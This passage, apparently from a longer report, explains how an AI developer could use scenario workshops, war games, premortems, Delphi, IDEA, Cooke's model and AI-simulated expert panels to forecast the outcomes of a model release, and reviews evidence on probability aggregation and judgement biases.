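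A signpost is useful only if it is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. Suppose someone considers all four scenarios equally likely. If an event has an 80% chance of happening in "Rush" and 20% in each of the others, seeing it raises the probability of "Rush" from 25% to 57%. If the chance in each of the others is 60%, the probability rises only to 31%. Heavy press coverage is a weak signpost because any new model gets it. Someone also has to check the signposts, so the misuse analyst agrees to review the list every Friday.

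Staff can observe most of the first axis before launch, but they can observe the second only once outsiders have the model. This is a reason to run a partner trial, though a trial that finds no problems proves little, because twenty partners with contracts and lawyers may spend a month without finding a problem that a million users would find in a day.

The pairs then exchange scenarios. In the stress-test rounds described in CISA's *Secure Tomorrow Series Scenario Workshop Facilitator Guide* (2023), one group presents its measures and another judges how relevant they are to its own scenario. The aim is a ranked list of measures that help in most or all of the scenarios. In this workshop, four weeks with partners does fairly well in every scenario. It loses some sales in "Ordinary Upgrade" and gives early warning in "Clever Users" and "Rush". In "Hidden Strength" it helps only if partners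 attempt long projects, so the product manager adds that requirement to the contract.

An option that does fairly well in every scenario can still be the wrong choice. If "Ordinary Upgrade" is nearly certain, the company would be giving up a month of sales to guard against unlikely scenarios. As with the refinery upgrade, the choice depends on how likely each scenario is. Researchers at Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, therefore recommend combining scenarios with forecasting, and argue that scenarios help people find the right questions to forecast. Next, the eight participants estimate the probability of the outcomes on each axis.

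### Testing one plan in detail

Once participants favour an option, they can test it by writing out how it would work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends this for government policy in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Its method is to write a plausible story in which the plan succeeds, ask repeatedly what happens next, and check whether everyone in the story is following their own incentives. The AI Futures Project found a gap in its own work this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development at a certain point, but realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, and had to add a crash programme earlier in the story to build it.

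The same questions work on a launch plan. Suppose the product manager proposes general release with human review of suspicious accounts. In the "Clever Users" scenario, the safeguards flag 400 accounts a day, but the misuse analyst can review only 60. After a week the backlog is 2,380, and the attackers have noticed that nobody is closing their accounts. The company needs either more analysts or a smaller release, which wasn't obvious until someone did the arithmetic.

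The AI Futures Project admits that writing a detailed story can make the writer more confident without resolving their confusion, and that the worst risk is becoming too attached to one scenario. A plan that works in "Clever Users" still needs to be tested against the other three scenarios. Koessler and Schuett would add emergencies, such as a stolen model or tests showing that a model is aware of its own situation, and would have developers write scenarios for several timeframes, from a few months to several years. They also note that little evidence shows that scenarios made this way come true. The evidence that they improve decisions is no stronger, and nobody appears to have compared developers that use them with those that don't.

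### One scenario per person

When a group writes a single scenario, readers can't tell who believed what. Eli Lifland and Charlie Griffin avoided this in a 2024 workshop on the future of AI by having each participant write their own. Each person described, in five stages, what would happen between that day and the arrival of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Participants then met in groups of three to review, discuss and revise their scenarios, and finished with free discussion.

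The reviewers said when they would expect superintelligence if they saw a colleague's scenario come true up to a given stage. They answered similar questions about the chances of humanity losing control and of a good future. These conditional questions separate disagreement about which events will happen from disagreement about what those events would imply.

Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form called the workshop a good use of their time. This is weak evidence, because people who volunteer for a scenario workshop probably like writing scenarios. More usefully, respondents said the writing had been more valuable than the discussion, and the organisers suggested that a future workshop might focus much more on writing. Lifland thought the main benefit was getting people to do something they had been meaning to do anyway.

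Romeo Dean and a colleague ran a modified version for a student AI safety group, with two hours of reading and discussion followed by four hours that alternated between silent writing and small groups. They dropped the conditional probabilities and thought this improved the session. They also added forecasts of seven AI test scores, which was too many for the time, and said afterwards that they would have asked for about three. The template with the "best guess" instruction comes from an even shorter, 75-minute version of Lifland and Griffin's workshop, held at a conference in late 2024.

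The format adapts easily to a release, where the five stages could be the final tests, internal use, launch week, the first month and the third month. Conditional questions would be more practical than they were for superintelligence, because the company will soon know whether the condition came true. All eight participants, including those who expect the model to finish six projects, can answer the question "If the model finishes 14 projects, what will customers be doing with it a month after launch?"

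### Playing the release as a game

The eight staff are writing about customers, rivals and criminals from their own point of view. In a role-play game, some of them have to act as those people. Intelligence Rising is the best-documented AI example. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, four of them with AI companies. Most had 8 to 12 players. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their actions secret. A facilitator then works out the results, some of which depend on dice rolls, including whether the most advanced AI turns out to be safe. A game takes four to five hours, according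 to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

Players often did things that few people would have put in a plan. Companies close to the most advanced AI tended to ignore safety until the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. When countries agreed to slow down, at least one team usually cheated. A runner-up sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

These patterns should not be read as forecasts, because the three facilitators helped design the game, decide what each action leads to, and co-wrote the paper. They also say that they push the stories in particular directions. They filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the analysis rests on memory. Games are good at producing reactions. The AI Futures Project values its own exercise because each player pursues the interests of one role, so nobody in the resulting scenario is conveniently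 passive. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, drew on more than a dozen such exercises, with hundreds of participants, for its scenario of rapid AI progress.

A full war game can take a year to prepare. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a form that takes much less work, the decision game, in which players spend an hour or two reading a prompt, answering questions about what they would do and explaining their reasons. In the invented company, the security specialist could play a criminal group, the customer manager a large client and the policy adviser a regulator, with one round each for launch week, the first month and the third month. If the security specialist gets round the safeguards in the first round with a method nobody had listed, the workshop will have been worth the time.

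### The premortem

In a premortem, a group supposes that its plan has failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007, and *The premortem*, by Collins, sets out his steps. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention. They read the reasons out one at a time, starting with the project manager. Afterwards, the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. For the invented release, the facilitator might say, "It is three months after launch, and we have just withdrawn the model."

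Klein's article cites a single experiment in support, in which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain an event. Those who imagined that it had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons than those who imagined that it might happen. Klein reported this as a 30% improvement in the ability to identify reasons correctly, but Collins points out that the experimenters never assessed the quality of the reasons.

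Later experiments tested the method. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 students in five conditions assessed a plan for an influenza lockdown. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with, and this experiment had no outcome to compare their confidence with. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also found that confidence fell more after imagining failure than after imagining success, among 53 students with a plan for changing passwords. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups did no better than individuals, though a sample that small could easily miss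 a difference.

The best evidence for premortems comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. They gave 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Some teams ran a premortem and others brainstormed. After 45 minutes, the premortem teams had found more risks that a panel of experts rated both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the serious problems that the original project had missed.

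A team may identify a risk and still not act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams at the start of year-long projects. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their games. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found something similar in four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence but led people to blame failure on luck and other things outside their control, and they did no more than other participants to improve their results.

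AI staff could easily make the same mistake and fill the list with reckless users and aggressive rivals. The facilitator can ask everyone for at least one cause that the company controls, such as a known gap in the safeguards that it left open to meet the release date. Each serious cause then needs a named owner and a note of which release option would prevent it.

Keeping a written list of the workshop's warnings and restricting who can read it seems better than keeping no record. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about premortems on government strategy, warn that leaks can undermine support for a plan and that some participants use the exercise to water a plan down or delay it. They held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and wrote nothing down. An AI developer has the same reasons for secrecy, and a list of imagined reasons for a disastrous launch would be awkward in a lawsuit. But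 without a record, nobody can later check which warnings were right or show that the executive received them.

### Drafting scenarios with generative AI

Language models can now quickly write up the scenarios, which used to take much of the time. At Unum, participants received cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates skilled jobs or that it displaces workers, and worked out sequences of events that could make each claim true by 2040. The strategy team had a language model turn the outlines into narratives, then made three-minute videos from them. Fazer's team gave a language model descriptions of 200 to 300 words and asked for more captivating versions. The team also asked for a second opinion on each scenario, with reasons why it might not be plausible.

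Ramirez and colleagues, who include an employee of each company, estimate that AI cut the time for producing narratives and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. That reduction applies to only part of the process. Fazer needed nearly two months to produce its first set of scenarios, and Unum started in January 2025 and presented its set in March. Both would have missed a launch six weeks away. Today's models are far better than those of early 2025, so drafting is probably faster now, but people still have to meet, disagree and check the results. Fazer asked outside experts to review its scenarios, and Unum's staff checked the model's research against the original documents.

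The two cases don't show whether AI made the scenarios better, because nobody wrote a set without it for comparison. A language model that drafts all four scenarios will tend to give them the same voice and ideas, so it should be used only after the organiser has collected the private notes. It may also know little about the developer's unreleased model, and its information about what AI can do may be a year old. Asking for a "captivating" version is risky in a document meant to inform a decision, since the liveliest story may get the most attention. It is better to copy the request for reasons why a scenario might not happen. In the invented company, the pairs could give their outlines to a model at lunchtime, ask it for the weakest step in each, and spend the afternoon arguing about the answers.

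## Turning scenarios into questions and individual probabilities

After the workshop, the eight staff have four scenarios and a list of signposts, but nobody has said how likely any of them is. A signpost such as "12 or more projects finished" still needs a deadline, a definition of "finished" and someone to judge the result before it can serve as a forecast question. Without these, one colleague may answer 10% and another 40% even though they expect the same events.

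### Writing a question that someone can judge

The organiser's first draft is "Will the model be able to do month-long projects soon after release?" Every important word in it is vague. The second draft is "Will the model complete at least half of the 20 month-long projects within 90 days of release?" It comes with resolution criteria:

- Release means the first day on which anyone outside the company can use the model, including partners.
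- A project is complete if the result passes tests that engineers wrote beforehand, without human help, in at least two of three attempts.
- Runs by the company and by one named outside tester both count, with any software around the model.
- The facilitator, who gives no forecast, announces the answer on day 90.
- If the release slips by more than three months, the question is void.

The rule about software probably matters most, given how much a better setup improved Claude Opus 4.6's result on one task.

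The workshop's matrix left out middling results, so the organiser asks for the probability of at least 8, at least 10 and at least 12 projects. This also catches inconsistent answers, because at least 12 projects can't be more likely than at least 8.

Experts can misread even careful questions. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 pilot that asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help. The researchers told them the hardest hacking puzzle the model could solve. Several then asked whether it could solve the puzzle once or every time, how well the victim was defended and how long the criminals had. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. A simple precaution is to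 show the draft question to two colleagues outside the panel, describe some awkward outcomes, such as a tenth project that passes only after an engineer restarts it, and check whether both give the same verdict on each.

Some questions need a condition, such as AI models reaching a stated ability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models reached several stated abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the question specified the year 2028. Comparing the two numbers shows how much the experts think those abilities would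 raise the risk. But a year without such an epidemic is likely at either probability, so it would be little evidence of whose forecasts were better. A developer that wants to measure how accurate its staff's forecasts are should mostly ask about less rare events that it can check within months.

### Question clusters

The answer to one question rarely shows which scenario is unfolding. In a 2020 Foreign Affairs article, "A Better Crystal Ball", J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, proposed using a cluster of questions for each scenario. An organisation writes its scenarios, breaks each into short-term questions and has people forecast the answers repeatedly. If the probabilities in one cluster rise together, that scenario is becoming more likely, and the organisation can prepare before the events happen.

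In the invented company, the product manager fills in this table for two of the workshop's signposts:

| | Ordinary Upgrade | Clever Users | Hidden Strength | Rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 70% | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| Chance that a free program running many copies gains 10,000 users in a month | 10% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that tasks longer than a day reach 10% of use in a month | 2% | 15% | 5% | 80% |

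The table implies an overall probability for each signpost. For the free program it is 0.70 × 10% + 0.20 × 70% + 0.06 × 10% + 0.04 × 40%, or about 23%. If the product manager answered 5% when asked directly, one of the numbers needs to change.

Suppose that a month after launch the free program has its 10,000 users but long tasks are still rare. For each scenario, the organiser multiplies the starting probability by the chance of seeing that combination in that scenario, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. "Clever Users" rises from 20% to 61%, and "Ordinary Upgrade" falls from 70% to 35%. The calculation assumes that one of the four scenarios will happen and that the two signposts are independent within each scenario. Neither assumption is quite true, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. Scoblic and Tetlock's method is also still a proposal, with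 little evidence yet on how early such clusters reveal the right scenario.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) would leave the probabilities out. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, they argue that governments can't rank AI risks by likelihood because expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude. They point out that influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the resulting preparations failed against COVID-19. They prefer to rate government capabilities by how useful they would be across many scenarios, and to revisit the ratings when events reach signposts agreed in advance. Their pilot rated 13 of 65 capabilities, and most decision rules produced nearly the same ranking.

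This works well for preparations that help in almost any future, such as knowing whom to call. It helps less with a release decision, because general availability is best in one scenario and harmful in another, so the choice depends on how likely each scenario is.

### Delphi

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert judgements without a meeting. It has four steps:

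1. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with written reasons.
2. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values.
3. Each expert revises their estimate or explains why they are keeping it.
4. The facilitator repeats this, usually for two or three rounds, until the answers stop moving.

Anonymity lets a junior engineer answer 40% without openly contradicting a director who said 3%. Panels can also be large because nobody has to meet. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025.

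The evidence for the accuracy of Delphi groups is fairly good. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over to specialists forecasting a new technology.

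People also move towards the group's average because they have seen it. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) found that a panel of cybersecurity experts moved closer together in their second estimates, although their written reasons rarely mentioned the panel's average. An organiser can discourage this by circulating the arguments a day before the numbers and asking people to explain any change to their estimates.

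Lorenz and Fritz say a three-round study usually takes three to four months, which is too long for a launch in six weeks. But that timeline is for outside experts with other jobs, and eight colleagues answering three questions could finish a round in an afternoon.

### IDEA and its four-step question

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. Experts first answer alone. They then see one another's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, mainly to clarify the wording, share evidence and test arguments. Each expert then gives a second estimate privately, and the organiser combines the second-round estimates mathematically. Nobody has to agree or change their mind, so IDEA suits a developer that wants to keep disagreement visible.

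Under the IDEA protocol, experts estimate a quantity by giving four numbers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the true value lies in that range. Giving the extremes first stops them from settling on a best guess and adding a little on either side. They choose their own confidence level because most people make the range too narrow when asked for a 90% interval.

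The policy adviser, for example, expects the new model to finish between 4 and 11 projects, with a best guess of 6 and 80% confidence. To compare people who chose different confidence levels, the organiser stretches each range to a common level:

new limit = best guess + (old limit − best guess) × (common level ÷ stated confidence)

When converted to the common 90% level, the policy adviser's range becomes 3.75 to 11.6. If about half of the remaining 10% of the probability lies above that range, the adviser should give at least 5% to "10 projects or more". If the adviser answers 2% instead, either the range or that answer needs rechecking.

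In 2010 Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question in three studies with 79 experts, who estimated disease rates or numbers of marine animals. Ranges adjusted to 80% confidence contained the true value 68% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but much less so than in most earlier studies. Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues that found the discussion step improved accuracy.

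Their own pilot shows that discussion within a group can hide how much experts disagree. Two groups of experts discussed the same puzzles separately. Without AI, the criminals' chance of success was 25%. For a model able to solve the fourth of five puzzles, three experts in one group initially estimated the chance at 55%, 40% and 60%, and ended at 60%, 55% and 60%. Two experts in the other group began at 35% and 32% and both ended at 33%. The first group had decided that solving hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the second had decided that real malware work is too messy for puzzles to reveal much.

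Anyone who saw only one group would have thought the experts agreed. The eight staff could likewise hold two separate discussions of four people each, with the researcher in one and the test engineer in the other. If the two groups reach very different estimates, the executive needs to hear about the disagreement.

### The Sheffield framework

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield framework (SHELF) at the University of Sheffield. It also begins with private judgements. Each expert gives a plausible range for a quantity, then a median and quartiles, the values that divide the range into four equally likely parts. The facilitator draws everyone's answers as curves and leads a discussion of the differences.

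The group then has to agree on a single curve. To avoid haggling, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Such an observer would give some weight to everyone's arguments, so an expert can accept a curve that differs from their own.

Of the four procedures, SHELF has the least evidence for its accuracy. Its result depends on one group and one facilitator, and often concerns quantities that nobody can later observe. It suits a team that needs one agreed input for a calculation, such as the number of servers to rent. For a release decision, the executive most needs to see the disagreement, which the agreed curve hides unless the organiser attaches the private judgements.

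### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the classical model, which tests experts instead of requiring them to agree. Each expert answers the questions of interest and about ten or more seed questions, whose true answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For every quantity, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

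If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke compares these shares, p, with the shares that actually occurred, s, over N seed questions:

2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

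Suppose two colleagues answer ten seed questions. The true answer falls outside the first colleague's range twice, once above and once below, for a score of 0.83. It falls outside the second's range four times, twice above and twice below, for a score of 0.10. If their ranges are equally narrow, the two additional misses leave the second colleague with about one-eighth of the first's weight.

A developer could take its seed questions from past releases, such as how many accounts the safeguards flagged in the first week after the last launch, or what share of customers had switched to the new model after a month. Staff who already know the answers would have to skip those questions, so a small company may struggle to find ten that work for everyone.

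### Equal or performance-based weights?

Critics doubt that experts who do well on seed questions will also do well on the questions that matter. Testing the weights on the same questions that produced them also overstates how well they work. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen retested 14 of Cooke's studies, leaving out one seed question at a time and predicting it with weights from the rest. Performance-based weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14, which could easily be luck. Cooke replied that this method puts performance-based weights at a disadvantage, because leaving out a question reduces the weight of whoever did best on it.

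In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger test, covering 33 studies. They calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions and used the other 20% to compare the methods. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. They did better because they produced narrower ranges, although equal weights were slightly better calibrated. Cooke's involvement calls for some caution, but the result is too one-sided to attribute to chance.

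Sometimes it hardly matters whether experts' answers are weighted equally or by performance. In a 2019 study, 22 ice-sheet specialists used Cooke's protocol to estimate future sea-level rise. Lorenz and Fritz pooled the specialists' answers with equal weights, and their median for 2050 under high warming was close to the published performance-weighted median.

Performance weights therefore seem worthwhile when an organisation has many good seed questions. The eight staff have none yet, and with ten questions, bad luck could leave the only person who has seen the model do something new with no weight. Past releases are also a poor guide to who will recognise a capability jump. Starting with equal weights is better, as is keeping everyone's answers so the company can use them in later releases.

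### Eight estimates and three averages

The eight staff follow IDEA. After the discussion, they give these probabilities that the model will complete at least half of the projects within 90 days of release:

2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 30%, 40%

The organiser can combine them in at least three ways. The mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = 103% / 8 = 12.9%

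The median is the middle value. With eight answers it lies halfway between the fourth and fifth, 5% and 8%, so it is 6.5%.

The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p). A probability of 40%, for example, gives odds of 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. It then multiplies all the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) = 0.091

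p = O / (1 + O) = 8.4%

The mean is almost twice the median, although both use the same eight answers. Changing one answer at a time shows why:

| | Original answers | 40% becomes 80% | 2% becomes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.9% | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Median | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.4% | 10.3% | 5.9% |

The mean depends on absolute differences, so when most answers are low, a few high ones can largely determine it. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are, and would still be 6.5% if the two highest forecasters were certain of success. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, so the difference between 0.1% and 2% affects it a lot. This makes sense if people giving tiny probabilities have thought carefully about them. But a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, so the organiser has to set a minimum answer, such as 0.1%.

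Each method suits a different explanation of the disagreement. The six lower answers average 5.5% and the two higher ones average 35%, so the mean of all eight gives the higher pair a weight of one-quarter. That is right for someone who thinks there is a one in four chance that the two high forecasters understand the situation and the other six don't. The median is safer if the outlying answers are probably mistakes or misreadings. The geometric mean of odds suits a group whose members have each seen some evidence and weighed it sensibly.

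Forecasting researchers sometimes push the combined estimate away from 50%, which they call extremising. If eight people have separate evidence that something is unlikely, the group should be more confident than any one member. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project used this method successfully in a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence. Raising the combined odds of 0.091 to the power of 1.5 would reduce the estimate from 8.4% to 2.7%. Extremising would be risky here because colleagues share much of their evidence and many of their errors.

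All three averages leave out the reasons for the answers. The engineer who answered 40% had watched the model finish the database migration. The security specialist answered 30%, expecting the outside tester's software to add several projects to the total. The test engineer answered 3% because the first three projects were the easiest to set up. More test runs could settle much of this disagreement before launch, but an executive who sees only "12.9%" would not know to ask for them.

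A group with no real dispute, answering 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8%, would also have a median of 6.5%. The organiser should therefore report all eight answers, each with a sentence of explanation, and at least two of the averages. The organiser doesn't need to include names, though in a group this small readers will often be able to tell who wrote each explanation.

### Using IDEA to model AI risk

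A benchmark score doesn't reveal how much harm a model could do. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, uses expert elicitation to fill this gap. Its December 2025 method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. The researchers' lists of attackers, targets and kinds of cyberattack give 560 combinations, from which they select a small representative set.
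2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using incident records and past cases.
4. Pick a benchmark for each factor and choose about five of its tasks, from easy to hard.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given level.
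6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range of possible annual harm.

The fifth step uses IDEA and its four-step question. The experts assume that the model solves the named task and any easier task more than 90% of the time, and usually fails at harder ones. This definition resolves the "once or every time?" question from the March pilot. The experts also have to infer what else such a model could do, because benchmark tasks differ from what criminals do.

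An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have worked. Small differences in these estimates compound, so five steps at 80% each give an overall chance of 33%, while five at 90% give 59%. Splitting an attack into more steps makes each one easier to estimate but creates more places for errors and misunderstandings. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a discussion of these models, a contributor reports that experts often interpret even very narrow steps differently, and worries that with broader questions they would imagine different scenarios altogether. The contributor also calls the assumption that factors are independent a limitation. For instance, if attacks become more profitable, more criminals will try them. Modelling such links would require more estimates from the experts.

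In the last step, the simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the harm. Because each run uses a single expert's estimates, the results never mix one person's optimism about defences with another's pessimism about attackers. Every expert has equal weight, and if they fall into two camps, both remain visible in the final distribution.

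In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They had the resources for a human panel on only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had up to 50 sets of estimates to make in each of two rounds. Experienced forecasters led an online discussion between the rounds.

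The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI starting point, apparently without noticing it. Some experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's, but others hardly did. Across the nine experts, the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the group's guess ran from 0.08 to 0.8. The researchers advise against using the study's exact figures for decisions yet.

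They also have little evidence that the estimates are right, because nobody can observe most of these factors. In one check, they secretly changed three of twelve starting probabilities before sending a scenario to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. For one step, they had raised the most likely value from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false.

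The main advantage for a developer is that experts can do the slow work of estimating months before a release, without knowing how the next model will score. When the test results arrive, the company looks up the estimates for the level the model reached, and nobody can adjust them to suit the launch. The drawback is that once a benchmark is saturated, new models all land on the top level, and the experts have to start again with a harder benchmark. Scores can rise quickly, as on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the study, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 60% later the same year.

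### Panels simulated by AI models

For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues took estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of people, prompting it with five different expert profiles. On the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together in the model, such gaps could make the human estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also varied less than the humans, and they sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which is inconsistent because the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can.

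Lorenz and Fritz ran a better test, because they could check some of the answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 simulating the experts, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks, compared with 12 to 20 for using the other agents' average. On two of the benchmarks, the panels' estimates became useless when the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark.

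On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown to the panel. A capability jump would create the same situation, so a simulated panel may be least reliable on the question that matters most before a release, though panels simulated with newer models may do better.

The spread of estimates from a simulated panel is also misleading. When Lorenz and Fritz gave one model different expert profiles, the first estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 after the profiles had exchanged views. Different models given the same profile differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five profiles of one model are so similar that they are closer to one opinion than to five. The first answers of several different models give a better sense of the uncertainty.

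*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) uses a single model to simulate a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition, with instructions to argue and then agree on one answer to each item. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so readers can trace every decision, but the paper doesn't compare the answers with those of human experts. A debate simulated by one model is weak evidence that real experts would disagree in the same places or agree on the same answer.

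Simulated panels are more useful for testing questions. In one study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, the briefing for a question about ransom payments listed the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the average payment, $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures, although the question was only about the payment. The researchers found the mistake in the experts' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. The organiser in the invented company could test all the draft questions this way in an hour, before any colleague sees them.

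A simulated panel can also provide an outside estimate to compare with the staff's answers. It cannot replace the engineer who watched the model finish the database migration, because no briefing will include that observation until the engineer writes it down. Any simulated answers should appear after the staff have given their first estimates, and on a separate line so that readers don't mistake five versions of one model and eight employees for a panel of thirteen people.

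## How stories and question wording distort judgement

The eight employees in the invented company spent a day writing stories about the future before they estimated probabilities, and that order affects their estimates. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that a detailed story can make an event seem more likely. They have also found that people give different answers about the same event when a question splits it into parts or mentions a number first. People make these errors even when they answer alone, so a private questionnaire does not prevent them. Some remedies take little effort, but the remedy for one error can make another worse.

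### Why a detailed story seems likelier

A flood that follows an earthquake in California is also a flood in North America, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 245 students about these events. Half estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year, averaging 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance that a Californian earthquake would cause such a flood, averaging 3.1%.

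People sometimes judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. The description fits a feminist much better than a bank teller, and the students apparently judged how well each statement fit the description instead of how probable it was.

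Professional forecasters also made the mistake of rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, 115 participants, most of them working analysts, estimated the chances of events in 1983. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete break in relations at 0.47%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the break would be if Russia invaded, which is fairly high, and don't lower it enough to allow for how unlikely the invasion is. Scenarios contain many such links, and each step makes the next more plausible while lowering the probability of the whole story.

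Critics have argued that people take "probable" to mean "plausible", or read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. Students bet on which sequence would appear somewhere in 20 rolls, and 125 of them could win $25. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could appear only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 playing for money, 65% chose the longer sequence, which looks more typical of a mostly green die. The question used neither "probable" nor "and", so misreading those words can't explain the result.

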